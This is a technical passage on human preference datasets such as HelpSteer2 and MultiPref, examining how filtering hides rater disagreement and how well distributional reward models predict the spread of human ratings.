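HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows how careful quality control can make a dataset unsuitable for measuring spread. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2*, wanted accurate average ratings for training a standard reward model. Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. The team then processed the labels in several steps:

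1. Three people rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it.
2. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed most.
3. The company that supplied the raters, Scale AI, checked the ratings. It removed the work of people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.
4. The team dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the data.

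In all, the process excluded about half of the ratings. Responses averaged 3.41 raters each, so about one in five needed extra raters. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the improvements and 0.791 after the final filter. Clearer instructions accounted for some of the increase, but discarding ratings that disagree also raises agreement automatically.

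In slides about the project, Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of a response with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Keeping only the three closest scores changes the average from 0.8 to 0. This is sensible if the 4 was a mistake, but it erases a real opinion if one person in five loves the response. The team acknowledged that differences can come from personal preferences as well as from misunderstandings.

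The filtering most affects responses that split people into opposite camps. Suppose 70% of people would give a response 4 and 30% would give it 0. The first three raters all agree 37% of the time. When they don't, two more people rate the response. With only two possible scores, at least three of the five ratings must match, and the team keeps those three. Either way, the response passes the final filter with three identical scores and no sign that it divides people.

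The filtering can preserve milder disagreement. If half of people would score a response 2 and half would score it 3, the first three ratings include both scores 75% of the time, and the team keeps all three. After filtering, this response looks more divisive than one that half of people would score 0 and half would score 4.

The final filter doesn't remove any responses that had five scores, because on a scale from 0 to 4, the three closest of five scores always fall within 2 points of each other. Only responses left with three or four scores could fail, such as one with scores of 1, 2 and 4.

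The main release contains only one combined score per response, so it can't show disagreement about that response. A distributional reward model could still learn a spread by pooling similar responses, but it would be wrong. In the 70–30 example, the combined score is 4 in 84% of cases and 0 in 16%, so a model that can't distinguish such responses would learn an 84–16 split. The variance would be 2.18 instead of 3.36, and the average would be 3.35 instead of 2.8. More data of the same kind would bring the model's estimates closer to these wrong values.

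Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual labels for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, with support from the datasets' creators. Their version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those the main release left out. The same person rated both responses to a prompt, one after the other, so researchers can convert the two scores into a preference. They can also measure the correlation between a rater's two scores, which comparisons don't show.

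Including the extra ratings can still make disagreement look less common than it is. Suppose half of people give a response 4 and half give it 0, so two random raters disagree 50% of the time. Calculating the rate of disagreement for each response from all its ratings, then averaging over many such responses, gives only 41%. The extra ratings lower some extreme estimates among disputed responses, but they don't correct the estimates for responses on which the first three raters agreed by chance. Using only the first three ratings for every response avoids the problem if the order of the ratings is known.

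According to NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the company developed the successor, HelpSteer3, with Scale AI and the translation company Translated. Its preference data includes individual graded comparisons, usually from up to three people. But Wang, He and colleagues note that these data were also carefully filtered. The remaining votes are probably more one-sided than the original ones, so individual labels alone don't guarantee an accurate measure of how much people disagreed.

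### What each dataset can show

In the table below, "pooled" means that a model can learn the quantity only by combining similar items, with no items rated by more than one person to check it against. "Partly" means that researchers can set a lower limit on lasting disagreement by comparing groups, or estimate it by linking one person's labels on different items.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Vote share | Score distribution | Lasting disagreement |
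|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1 | Pooled | No | No |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | 1 | Pooled | No | Partly |
| PRISM | Usually 1 | Pooled | Pooled | Partly |
| OpenAssistant | Several, averaged | No | No | No |
| HelpSteer2, main release | 3, combined | No | Distorted | No |
| HelpSteer2, individual labels | 3 to 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| HelpSteer3 | Up to 3 | Distorted | No | No |
| PandaLM test set | 3 | Roughly | No | No |
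| MultiPref | 4 | Yes | No | Partly |
| Community Alignment | 1, or at least 10 | Yes, on shared prompts | No | Partly |
| DICES | 60 or more | For safety only | No | Partly |
| Infinity-Chat | 25 | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" means that the data can support estimates over many items, though the vote share for any single item may be imprecise. In MultiPref, for example, four raters will often agree by chance on a pair that divides people evenly.

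HelpSteer2's individual labels best suit a distributional reward model that predicts scores, among the larger datasets. Infinity-Chat is better for checking predictions about particular responses. For predicting vote shares, MultiPref has more prompts with several raters than Community Alignment, but Community Alignment has more raters on each shared prompt.

### How often do raters disagree?

Two papers measured disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and reported quite different rates.

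| Measure | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging preferences (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 39% of pairs | 24% of pairs |
| Strong preferences in both directions (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 11% of pairs | 15% of pairs |
| Any preferences in opposite directions (Wang, He and colleagues) | 45.6% of pairs | – |
| Helpfulness scores at least 2 points apart (Wang, He and colleagues) | – | 43.5% of responses |

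The MultiPref figures of 39% and 45.6% differ because their definitions differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues excluded pairs on which every rater declared a tie or had only a slight preference. Wang, He and colleagues counted any pair with opposing preferences, however slight.

The two papers measured different things in HelpSteer2. The 24% is the share of pairs on which raters preferred different responses, while the 43.5% is the share of single responses with widely separated scores. A strict rater and a generous one can score the same response 2 points apart and still prefer the same response in a pair, so differences in strictness could explain much of the gap between the two figures.

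Converting scores into preferences also hides some disagreements. If a rater gives both responses a 3, the conversion records a tie, although the rater might prefer one. This may partly explain why HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref, where people compared the responses directly, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters.

The number of raters affects these rates too. Suppose 90% of people prefer A on every pair. The chance of seeing at least one vote for each side is:

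| Raters per pair | Pairs with votes on both sides |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 25 | 93% |

Public opinion is the same in every row, so two random raters disagree 18% of the time regardless of how many people vote. This makes the disagreement rate a better basis for comparing datasets.

The agreement scores from Zhang, Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, are quadratic weighted Cohen's kappas. This statistic penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a case where one rater calls A much better and another calls B much better lowers kappa far more than a case where they disagree about whether A is slightly or much better. If raters use the scale in similar ways, kappa is approximately the share of the variance in labels that comes from differences between pairs. In that case, about 27% of the variance in MultiPref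 comes from the pairs, and the other 73% comes from lasting disagreement and momentary noise combined.

The HelpSteer2 figure of 0.389 is even lower than the 0.465 that Wang, Dong and colleagues reported for their first ratings. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because 0.465 is for the helpfulness scores themselves, while 0.389 is for preferences calculated by subtracting one score from another, which combines the noise in both.

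Disagreement also depends on which quality people judge. Wang, He and colleagues found that all raters gave consistent labels on harmlessness for 87% of MultiPref pairs, but that raters had opposing preferences on helpfulness for 43%. In HelpSteer2, correctness scores differed by at least 2 points for 42% of responses, almost as often as helpfulness scores did. Even on correctness, which may sound more objective, raters can miss errors or disagree about how serious they are.

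The same researchers looked for signs of separate camps of opinion. They found separated clusters of helpfulness scores for 28.2% of HelpSteer2 responses and of overall preferences for 37.2% of MultiPref pairs. These figures probably overstate how common real camps are. Suppose 30% of people give a response 1, 40% give it 2 and 30% give it 3, so opinions have a single peak. Three raters will still produce a mixture of 1s and 3s with no 2s about 16% of the time, which will look like two camps if one empty score is enough to separate clusters.

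### Why do raters disagree?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read examples of diverging preferences and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. An example could have more than one cause.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
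| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the response | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual mistakes or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words to go through the factors to consider, while the other used 53 words to say that it depends on personal preference. Either could suit someone, depending on how much help they wanted. In one ambiguous prompt, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described such a server, and the other started acting like one.

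The differences between the datasets partly reflect their prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which raters wrote to provoke bad behavior. HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and its raters had instructions to flag unsafe content. This may help explain why disagreements about safety refusals appeared only in MultiPref.

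The percentages come from small samples. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then independently labeled 50 new pairs from each. The three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. For a cause found in 20% of pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs and 11 with 50.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than from errors. Their examples make this plausible, but they inferred the reasons from the texts and did not ask the raters. A rater who chose the short answer about necklaces may prefer short answers in general, or may have found the choice close and would pick the long answer next time. Either way, the disagreement would fit the category "length". The frequencies therefore show what raters probably disagreed about, but without repeat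 labels we can't tell how much of the disagreement would remain if the same raters judged the answers again.

Changing one part of the labeling process at a time can test explanations for disagreement that reading the responses can only suggest. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same data labeled several times to examine whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the raters or the wording of the task.

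### Whose opinions do the labels measure?

A dataset with many labels may still represent few people. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues relied on a core group of about 30 raters, recruited through the freelancing website Upwork and from experienced American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Scale AI supplied about 1,000 American raters for HelpSteer2. MultiPref's raters came from the research platform Prolific. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count 189 of them, while *ResponseRank* reports 227.

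The number of raters limits the precision of any estimate about lasting preferences. Suppose half the public always prefers headings, the other half never does, and a dataset's raters are a random sample of the public. The share of raters who prefer headings has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 30 raters, about 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. Collecting another 100,000 labels from the same 30 raters would not reduce the 9-point standard error.

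Raters are rarely a random sample of a chatbot's users. Half of MultiPref's labels come from people with graduate degrees in a relevant field. In the earlier example, where 90% of experts and 50% of ordinary raters prefer A, A's average vote share in the dataset is 70%. If 10% of a chatbot's users were experts, A's share among users would be 54%. A developer can correct for this by weighting the two groups differently, because MultiPref records which raters are experts.

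PRISM is better for describing opinion in the United States and the United Kingdom because it includes samples designed to match their census populations. HelpSteer2 can't be used to describe opinion in most of the world. Its developers also removed non-English prompts and most prompts containing code, because the raters lacked the skills to judge them.

The datasets also differ in whether raters judge responses to their own requests. In HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, raters took part in the conversation. In HelpSteer2, MultiPref and Infinity-Chat, raters judged responses to prompts written by other people and had to guess what those people wanted, so some of their disagreement is about what the request meant. For example, the person who asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server presumably knew what kind of answer they wanted.

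## How well do trained reward models predict the spread?

Some reward models are somewhat better than chance at identifying responses that people disagree about. It is less clear whether they also predict the right amount of spread, because few researchers have compared a predicted spread with several people's labels on the same item, and the main tests had only three to five raters per item.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

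The usual test compares the model's predicted distribution with the distribution of several raters' labels on held-out items. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. On a scale with steps of 1, it equals the sum, over all scores, of the absolute difference between the predicted and real shares of ratings at or below that score. With N possible scores, the largest distance is N − 1 (*Reward Model Perspectives*, 2025), so the maximum on a scale from 0 to 4 is 4.

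The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not depend on the order of the scores. It averages the two distributions, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. Zero means the distributions are identical.

Suppose 90% of raters give a response a 4 and 10% give it a 3. One model predicts 90% 4s and 10% 2s, and another predicts 90% 4s and 10% 0s. The Wasserstein distances are 0.1 and 0.3, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both models.

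*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to argue for training on the Wasserstein distance. That distance depends on the value given to each category, and two of the paper's six response categories, "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful", both have a value of −1. The distance between them is therefore zero, so training would not penalize a model for mistaking a useless answer for a dangerous one.

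The distance between the predicted and actual distributions of ratings is hard to interpret without a baseline. For every response, the simplest baseline predicts the distribution of all ratings in the dataset. A model that can't beat this baseline is no more accurate than one that ignores the response it is scoring.

A model can beat the single-distribution baseline without predicting which responses divide people, if it predicts each response's average well and adds the same spread every time. A fair test of spread needs such a model as a second baseline.

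### The error of a perfect model

A model that knows every vote share exactly will still miss the observed shares, because the raters are only a sample. With m independent raters and a true vote share p, its expected squared error is the square of the standard error given earlier:

p(1 − p)/m.

| Raters per pair | Error at a 50–50 split | Error at a 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.030 |
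| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

The best model in *Judging with Confidence* had an error of 0.076 on pairs with ten labels each. Sampling noise can account for at most 0.025 of that, so the model's typical error was at least 23 percentage points.

Researchers can also estimate the noise from the labels and subtract it. If m raters label each pair and q is the observed vote share on a pair, the average of q(1 − q)/(m − 1) over all pairs is an unbiased estimate of the noise, even with only two raters per pair.

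Noise in the ratings adds the same amount, on average, to every model's squared error, so the best model still has the lowest average error. With the Wasserstein distance, a worse model can get a better result. Suppose 10% of people would give a response a 0, 20% a 1, 40% a 2, 20% a 3 and 10% a 4. If three random people rate the response, a model that predicts these exact percentages has an average distance of 0.70 from their ratings. A model that predicts equal numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s, and no 0s or 4s, has an average distance of 0.59. Three raters often include nobody who would give a 0 or a 4, so a model can get a lower distance by leaving those ratings out.

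The Jensen–Shannon divergence can also favor predictions that are too narrow. For ratings, squaring the differences between the predicted and observed cumulative shares before adding them up fixes this.

Another solution is to score the prediction against one rater at a time with a proper scoring rule, then average the scores. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against individual raters for subjective tasks in general. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how well a model will do against a randomly chosen rater, whereas scoring against a panel's combined label can introduce bias.

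They also propose a more intuitive measure, rater equivalence. It compares the model with simulated panels of increasing size, starting with one rater. Each panel uses its members' labels to predict another rater's label. The model's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that beats it. In one example it is 1.96, so the model is about as useful as asking two people. For a distributional reward model, this measure would show how many real votes its predicted distribution can replace.

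Some test sets distort the spread of human ratings. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a model that predicts score distributions for AI-generated images. Several people rated each image in the test set, and the developers then dropped the highest and lowest scores for each image. Ratings of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5 become three 3s, so a model that correctly predicted some 1s and 5s would look wrong.

### Can reward models spot pairs that divide raters?

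Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They tested each model on 500 other pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

Their mean-and-variance model learns from graded comparisons. It uses the fixed cut-offs explained earlier to predict a probability for each of the five labels. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the shares of raters who chose each label.

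The model also assumes a correlation between a rater's two scores, equal to the share of ties times a multiplier of 0, 0.5 or 1, whichever works best on separate data. Suppose the scores for both responses have a standard deviation of 1 and half the raters declare a tie. With a multiplier of 1, the correlation is 0.5, and the variance of the score difference falls from 2 to 1. The model can therefore fit frequent ties between two similar jokes without predicting that raters agree on how good the jokes are.

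The researchers leave the correlation out after training because a new pair has no tie count. The model then gives a mean and a spread for each response, but turning these into a vote share would require guessing the correlation.

They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts what proportion of raters will give a response each of the five possible scores, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. They measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest scores. The product is 0.09 if the classifier predicts 30% of raters at each end, and 0.03 if it predicts 5% at the bottom and 60% at the top.

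The divisiveness test measures how well a model finds pairs on which raters strongly preferred different responses. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen pair that isn't divided. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy in the table is how often the model preferred the same response as a rater.

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
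|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every rater's label | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, older loss | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

The older loss, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses only which response won. Two much larger single-score models did no better than chance on MultiPref (0.49 for Skywork's model and 0.40 for NVIDIA's Nemotron), so greater size alone evidently doesn't solve this problem.

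These differences are uncertain. At the rates of strong disagreement given earlier, a test set of 500 pairs would have only 55 to 75 divided pairs, so each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.04. The gap between 0.57 and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 is meaningless, and even the classifier's lead is tentative.

### Why more labels did not help Bradley-Terry

A Bradley-Terry model has no output for spread, so the researchers treated a small difference between two scores as a sign of disagreement. But a small difference can also mean that everyone finds the responses equally good.

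Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained another single-score model to predict average HelpSteer2 ratings. Its average score difference was 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed which response was better, 1.34 on strongly divided pairs, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. Looking for the smallest differences therefore finds ties before divided pairs, which probably explains why several results are below 0.5.

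Training on every rater's label makes the Bradley-Terry model less confident. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with a clear favorite, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. The extra labels can distinguish an agreed tie from a pair that divided raters, but the model can't represent that difference because it gives each response a single score.

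One of the two mean-and-variance models is trained with an older loss, which doesn't use the extra information in graded labels about ties and the strength of preferences. Its AUROC is still about 0.1 higher than that of Bradley-Terry trained on every rater's label, so the gain must come from the model and its loss. However, its accuracy on MultiPref falls to 53%, barely better than chance.

The newer loss restores the accuracy and raises the AUROC on MultiPref from 0.55 to 0.62. These gains could come from its use of ties and grades, from the correlation it adds, or from both. Training it on labels stripped of their grades would show how much the extra information matters. The classifier's advantage on HelpSteer2 has even more possible causes. It learns from ratings of each response instead of differences between ratings, it can represent any distribution over the five scores, and it uses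 a different formula for divisiveness.

None of these comparisons varies the number of raters per item, so they can't show how many raters a model needs for training.

### Ranking the spread and measuring it

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks pairs, so the classifier's result would stay the same if every divisiveness score were ten times too large.

A developer couldn't read the mean-and-variance model's outputs as the real spread of human scores without adjusting them against several raters' labels. To keep training stable, the researchers replaced the bell curve's cumulative probability with the logistic function, which is more spread out, so an output of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8. They also added 0.05 to the predicted probability of each of the five labels and rescaled the total to 1, so no label's probability could exceed 84% during training. These choices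 distort the size of the predicted spread but may do little harm to the ranking.

A rough ranking is still useful. The researchers applied the classifier to responses in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. For 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and another eight were ambiguous. Both are plausible reasons for people to disagree. However, they didn't collect votes on these responses or count how often the same features appear in lower-ranked prompts.

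Language models used as judges are also poor at detecting disagreement. In another test by the same team, a language model picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of pairs with a clear favorite. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of the probabilities that such judges assign across scores with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses. The two correlated weakly for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and not at all for complexity and verbosity.

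### *Diffusion Reward Models*

The model from Wang, He and colleagues represents a distribution as a set of sampled scores. A language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of ten steps to produce a score. The researchers train this network by adding noise to known scores and teaching it to predict the added noise. If similar training responses have scores of 1 and 4, some samples should end up near 1 and others near 4, so the distribution can have two peaks.

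The main version learned from 569,000 examples that cover 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) assembled this collection from eight datasets, and each example has a single score for each quality it covers. Dorka, who used the same collection, lists the datasets and their sizes. People labeled only HelpSteer and BeaverTails, together about 11% of the examples, and language models scored the rest.

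The training data therefore never include several raters' opinions of one response. The model learns how scores vary among similar responses, and most of those scores come from language models.

A second version was trained on 273,000 comparisons. These contain no scores, so the researchers assigned 0.5 to every preferred response and −0.5 to every rejected one. A type of response that sometimes wins and sometimes loses then gets both scores in training, even if every rater finds it mediocre. Two peaks in this version's predictions would therefore not be evidence that raters are split into two groups.

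Wang, He and colleagues compared the main version's predictions with individual human ratings from HelpSteer2. Lower values are better in every column. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed proportions for each score.

| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
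| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Same distribution for every response | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Same bell curve for every response | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Single score | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

On helpfulness, the diffusion model beats all the baselines on all three measures. On correctness, it has the best Wasserstein distance but does slightly worse than the fixed distribution on the other two measures. Only the Wasserstein distance gives credit for near misses, so this pattern would arise if the model usually put a response in roughly the right part of the scale but got the proportions wrong.

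One entry in the table looks like a copying error. The first two helpfulness figures for the single score are identical to those for the bell curve, and an L1 distance of 1.407 can't occur with a Jensen–Shannon divergence as low as 0.254. The comparison with the fixed distribution doesn't depend on this row.

The larger problem is that no baseline combines predicted averages with one fixed spread. Without one, we can't rule out that the diffusion model's whole advantage came from predicting averages well. The distances also include considerable sampling noise. In the earlier example, a perfect model had a Wasserstein distance of 0.70 with three raters and would still have 0.58 with five. A result of 0.80 could therefore be close to the best possible, depending on how much people really disagree about these responses.

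Another doubt is that the sampling settings may distort the predicted spread. A setting called guidance controls how strongly the text influences each sampling step. At 1, the samples follow the distribution that the model learned, but the researchers normally use 7, which exaggerates the influence of the text. They chose 7 because it raised accuracy on RewardBench v2, a test of picking the best response, from 57.6% to 65.6%.

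Accuracy also fell from 65.6% with ten steps to 49.4% with 100, although more steps should normally follow the learned distribution more closely.

The predicted spread helped identify unreliable decisions. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, setting aside the 30% of pairs the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. A single-score model could do something similar by setting aside pairs with nearly equal scores. A more specific test of the spread was to keep every item and subtract 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score. This improved the choice of the best response by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points.

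### What three to five raters can confirm about separate peaks

Wang, He and colleagues also tested whether the model predicts several peaks when people disagree. They rounded its sampled scores to the 0 to 4 scale and counted a prediction as having several peaks if the samples fell into separate regions.

| Human ratings of the response | Several peaks, helpfulness | Several peaks, correctness |
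|---|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

Responses with several predicted peaks tend to have more widely spread ratings, but this is a weak signal for any one response. For helpfulness, about 53% of responses with several predicted peaks would have ratings at least 2 points apart, compared with 43% of all responses. Part of the trend may come from the average rating, because ratings in the middle of the scale have room to spread in both directions.

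Human ratings this sparse can't confirm that the peaks are real. As with the separated clusters in HelpSteer2, a few raters can appear split into two groups by chance. In the single-peaked example above, three random raters will leave an unused score between two of their ratings about 40% of the time. If all five scores are equally likely, the chance of such a gap is 62% with either three or five raters.

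The opposite mistake is also common. If half of people would give a response 0 and half would give it 4, three raters will all give the same score 25% of the time, and five raters will do so 6% of the time.

One rating far from the others could also be a mistake. If each camp must have at least two people, it takes at least four raters to show two peaks and six to show three, and more if they divide unevenly.

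Three raters per response can still test a model's predictions across many responses. Suppose a model predicts, for each of 1,000 responses, that half of raters would choose 0 and half would choose 4. If the predictions are right, the three raters should be unanimous on about 250 responses, and nobody should choose a 2. If many raters do choose a 2, the predicted peaks at 0 and 4 are wrong. The test by Ahdritz and colleagues applies the same idea to votes instead of ratings.

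Infinity-Chat has 25 ratings per response, which would allow a closer look at single responses. Jiang and colleagues used it to test whether reward models and language models predict the average rating, but they did not compare a predicted distribution with the 25 ratings. Correlations with the human ratings were much lower for the responses that divided raters most. Some of this drop is probably statistical, since a response that divides people can't have an average near either end of the scale, and a narrower range of averages tends to lower a correlation.

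### Quantile models and other untested spreads

Dorka's quantile model outputs 19 scores for each quality, one for every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th. Training penalizes errors unevenly. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for a prediction one point too low and 0.1 for a prediction one point too high, so the average penalty is lowest when 10% of the labels are above the prediction.

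A second network uses the prompt to set a weight for each quality. The model then takes a weighted average of the qualities' 5th percentiles, another of their 10th percentiles, and so on. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging percentiles can remove disagreement that a real mixture would keep. Suppose everyone gives a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two qualities have equal weight. Every percentile of the average is 0.5, so the model predicts no spread. But if half of people cared only about helpfulness and half only about safety, their overall scores would split evenly between 0 and 1.

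The model learned from the same collection as the diffusion model, with one score per quality. Dorka tested it on RewardBench, where it scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model with single scores. This test reduces each distribution to its mean, so it measures only preference accuracy.

Dorka also trained two chatbots, one to maximize the mean score and one with an extra penalty for low scores. The second chatbot's responses scored higher at the 5th to 25th percentiles and had about the same mean score. But the percentiles came from the quantile model itself, so the experiment can't show that fewer people would dislike the responses. Dorka did not train on conflicting labels from several raters and leaves that to future work.

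A basic check of the predicted percentiles would need only one human rating per response. About 10% of the ratings should fall below the predicted 10th percentile, though many tied ratings would complicate this. Passing the check would show only that the predicted spread is right on average, because separating disagreement among raters from differences between responses takes several raters per response.

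The benchmark results in *Diffusion Reward Models* have the same limitation, because they measure how well each model picks the better response. Wang, He and colleagues report averages of 66.2 for their own model, 64.1 for a quantile model, 66.1 for a mean-and-variance model called URM, and 67.0 for a larger model called LDL-Reward. Their test against individual ratings included only their own model and the simple baselines, so it can't show whether samples represent human disagreement better than quantiles or a bell curve.

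Other tests used artificial data or checked something other than accuracy. Li and colleagues had no real crowd data, so they had a commercial language model play different people and label 24,000 responses. Fang and colleagues supplement comparisons with labels that show whether a response's score is above each of two fixed levels. In a simulation with known answers, their model recovered both the mean and the variance, unlike models that learned only from comparisons. The simulation supports the theory, but real raters' scores may not follow a bell curve, and raters may not agree on where the levels are.

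*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* describes a model with separate outputs for the average preference and the amount of disagreement. The model performed well on artificial data. On HelpSteer3 pairs that divided annotators, its estimates of disagreement and of uncertainty from lack of data were less closely correlated than those of a standard method. A lower correlation is desirable if the two quantities are really separate, but it does not show that either estimate is accurate.

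A developer could also use a group of reward models and predict the vote share from the fraction that prefers A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a fairly small group can be enough. This is because if each of K reward models copied a randomly chosen rater exactly, the group's average squared error would be p(1 − p)/K, or at most 0.01 with 25 models. Building such a group is difficult because nobody can observe a rater's opinion of every possible response.
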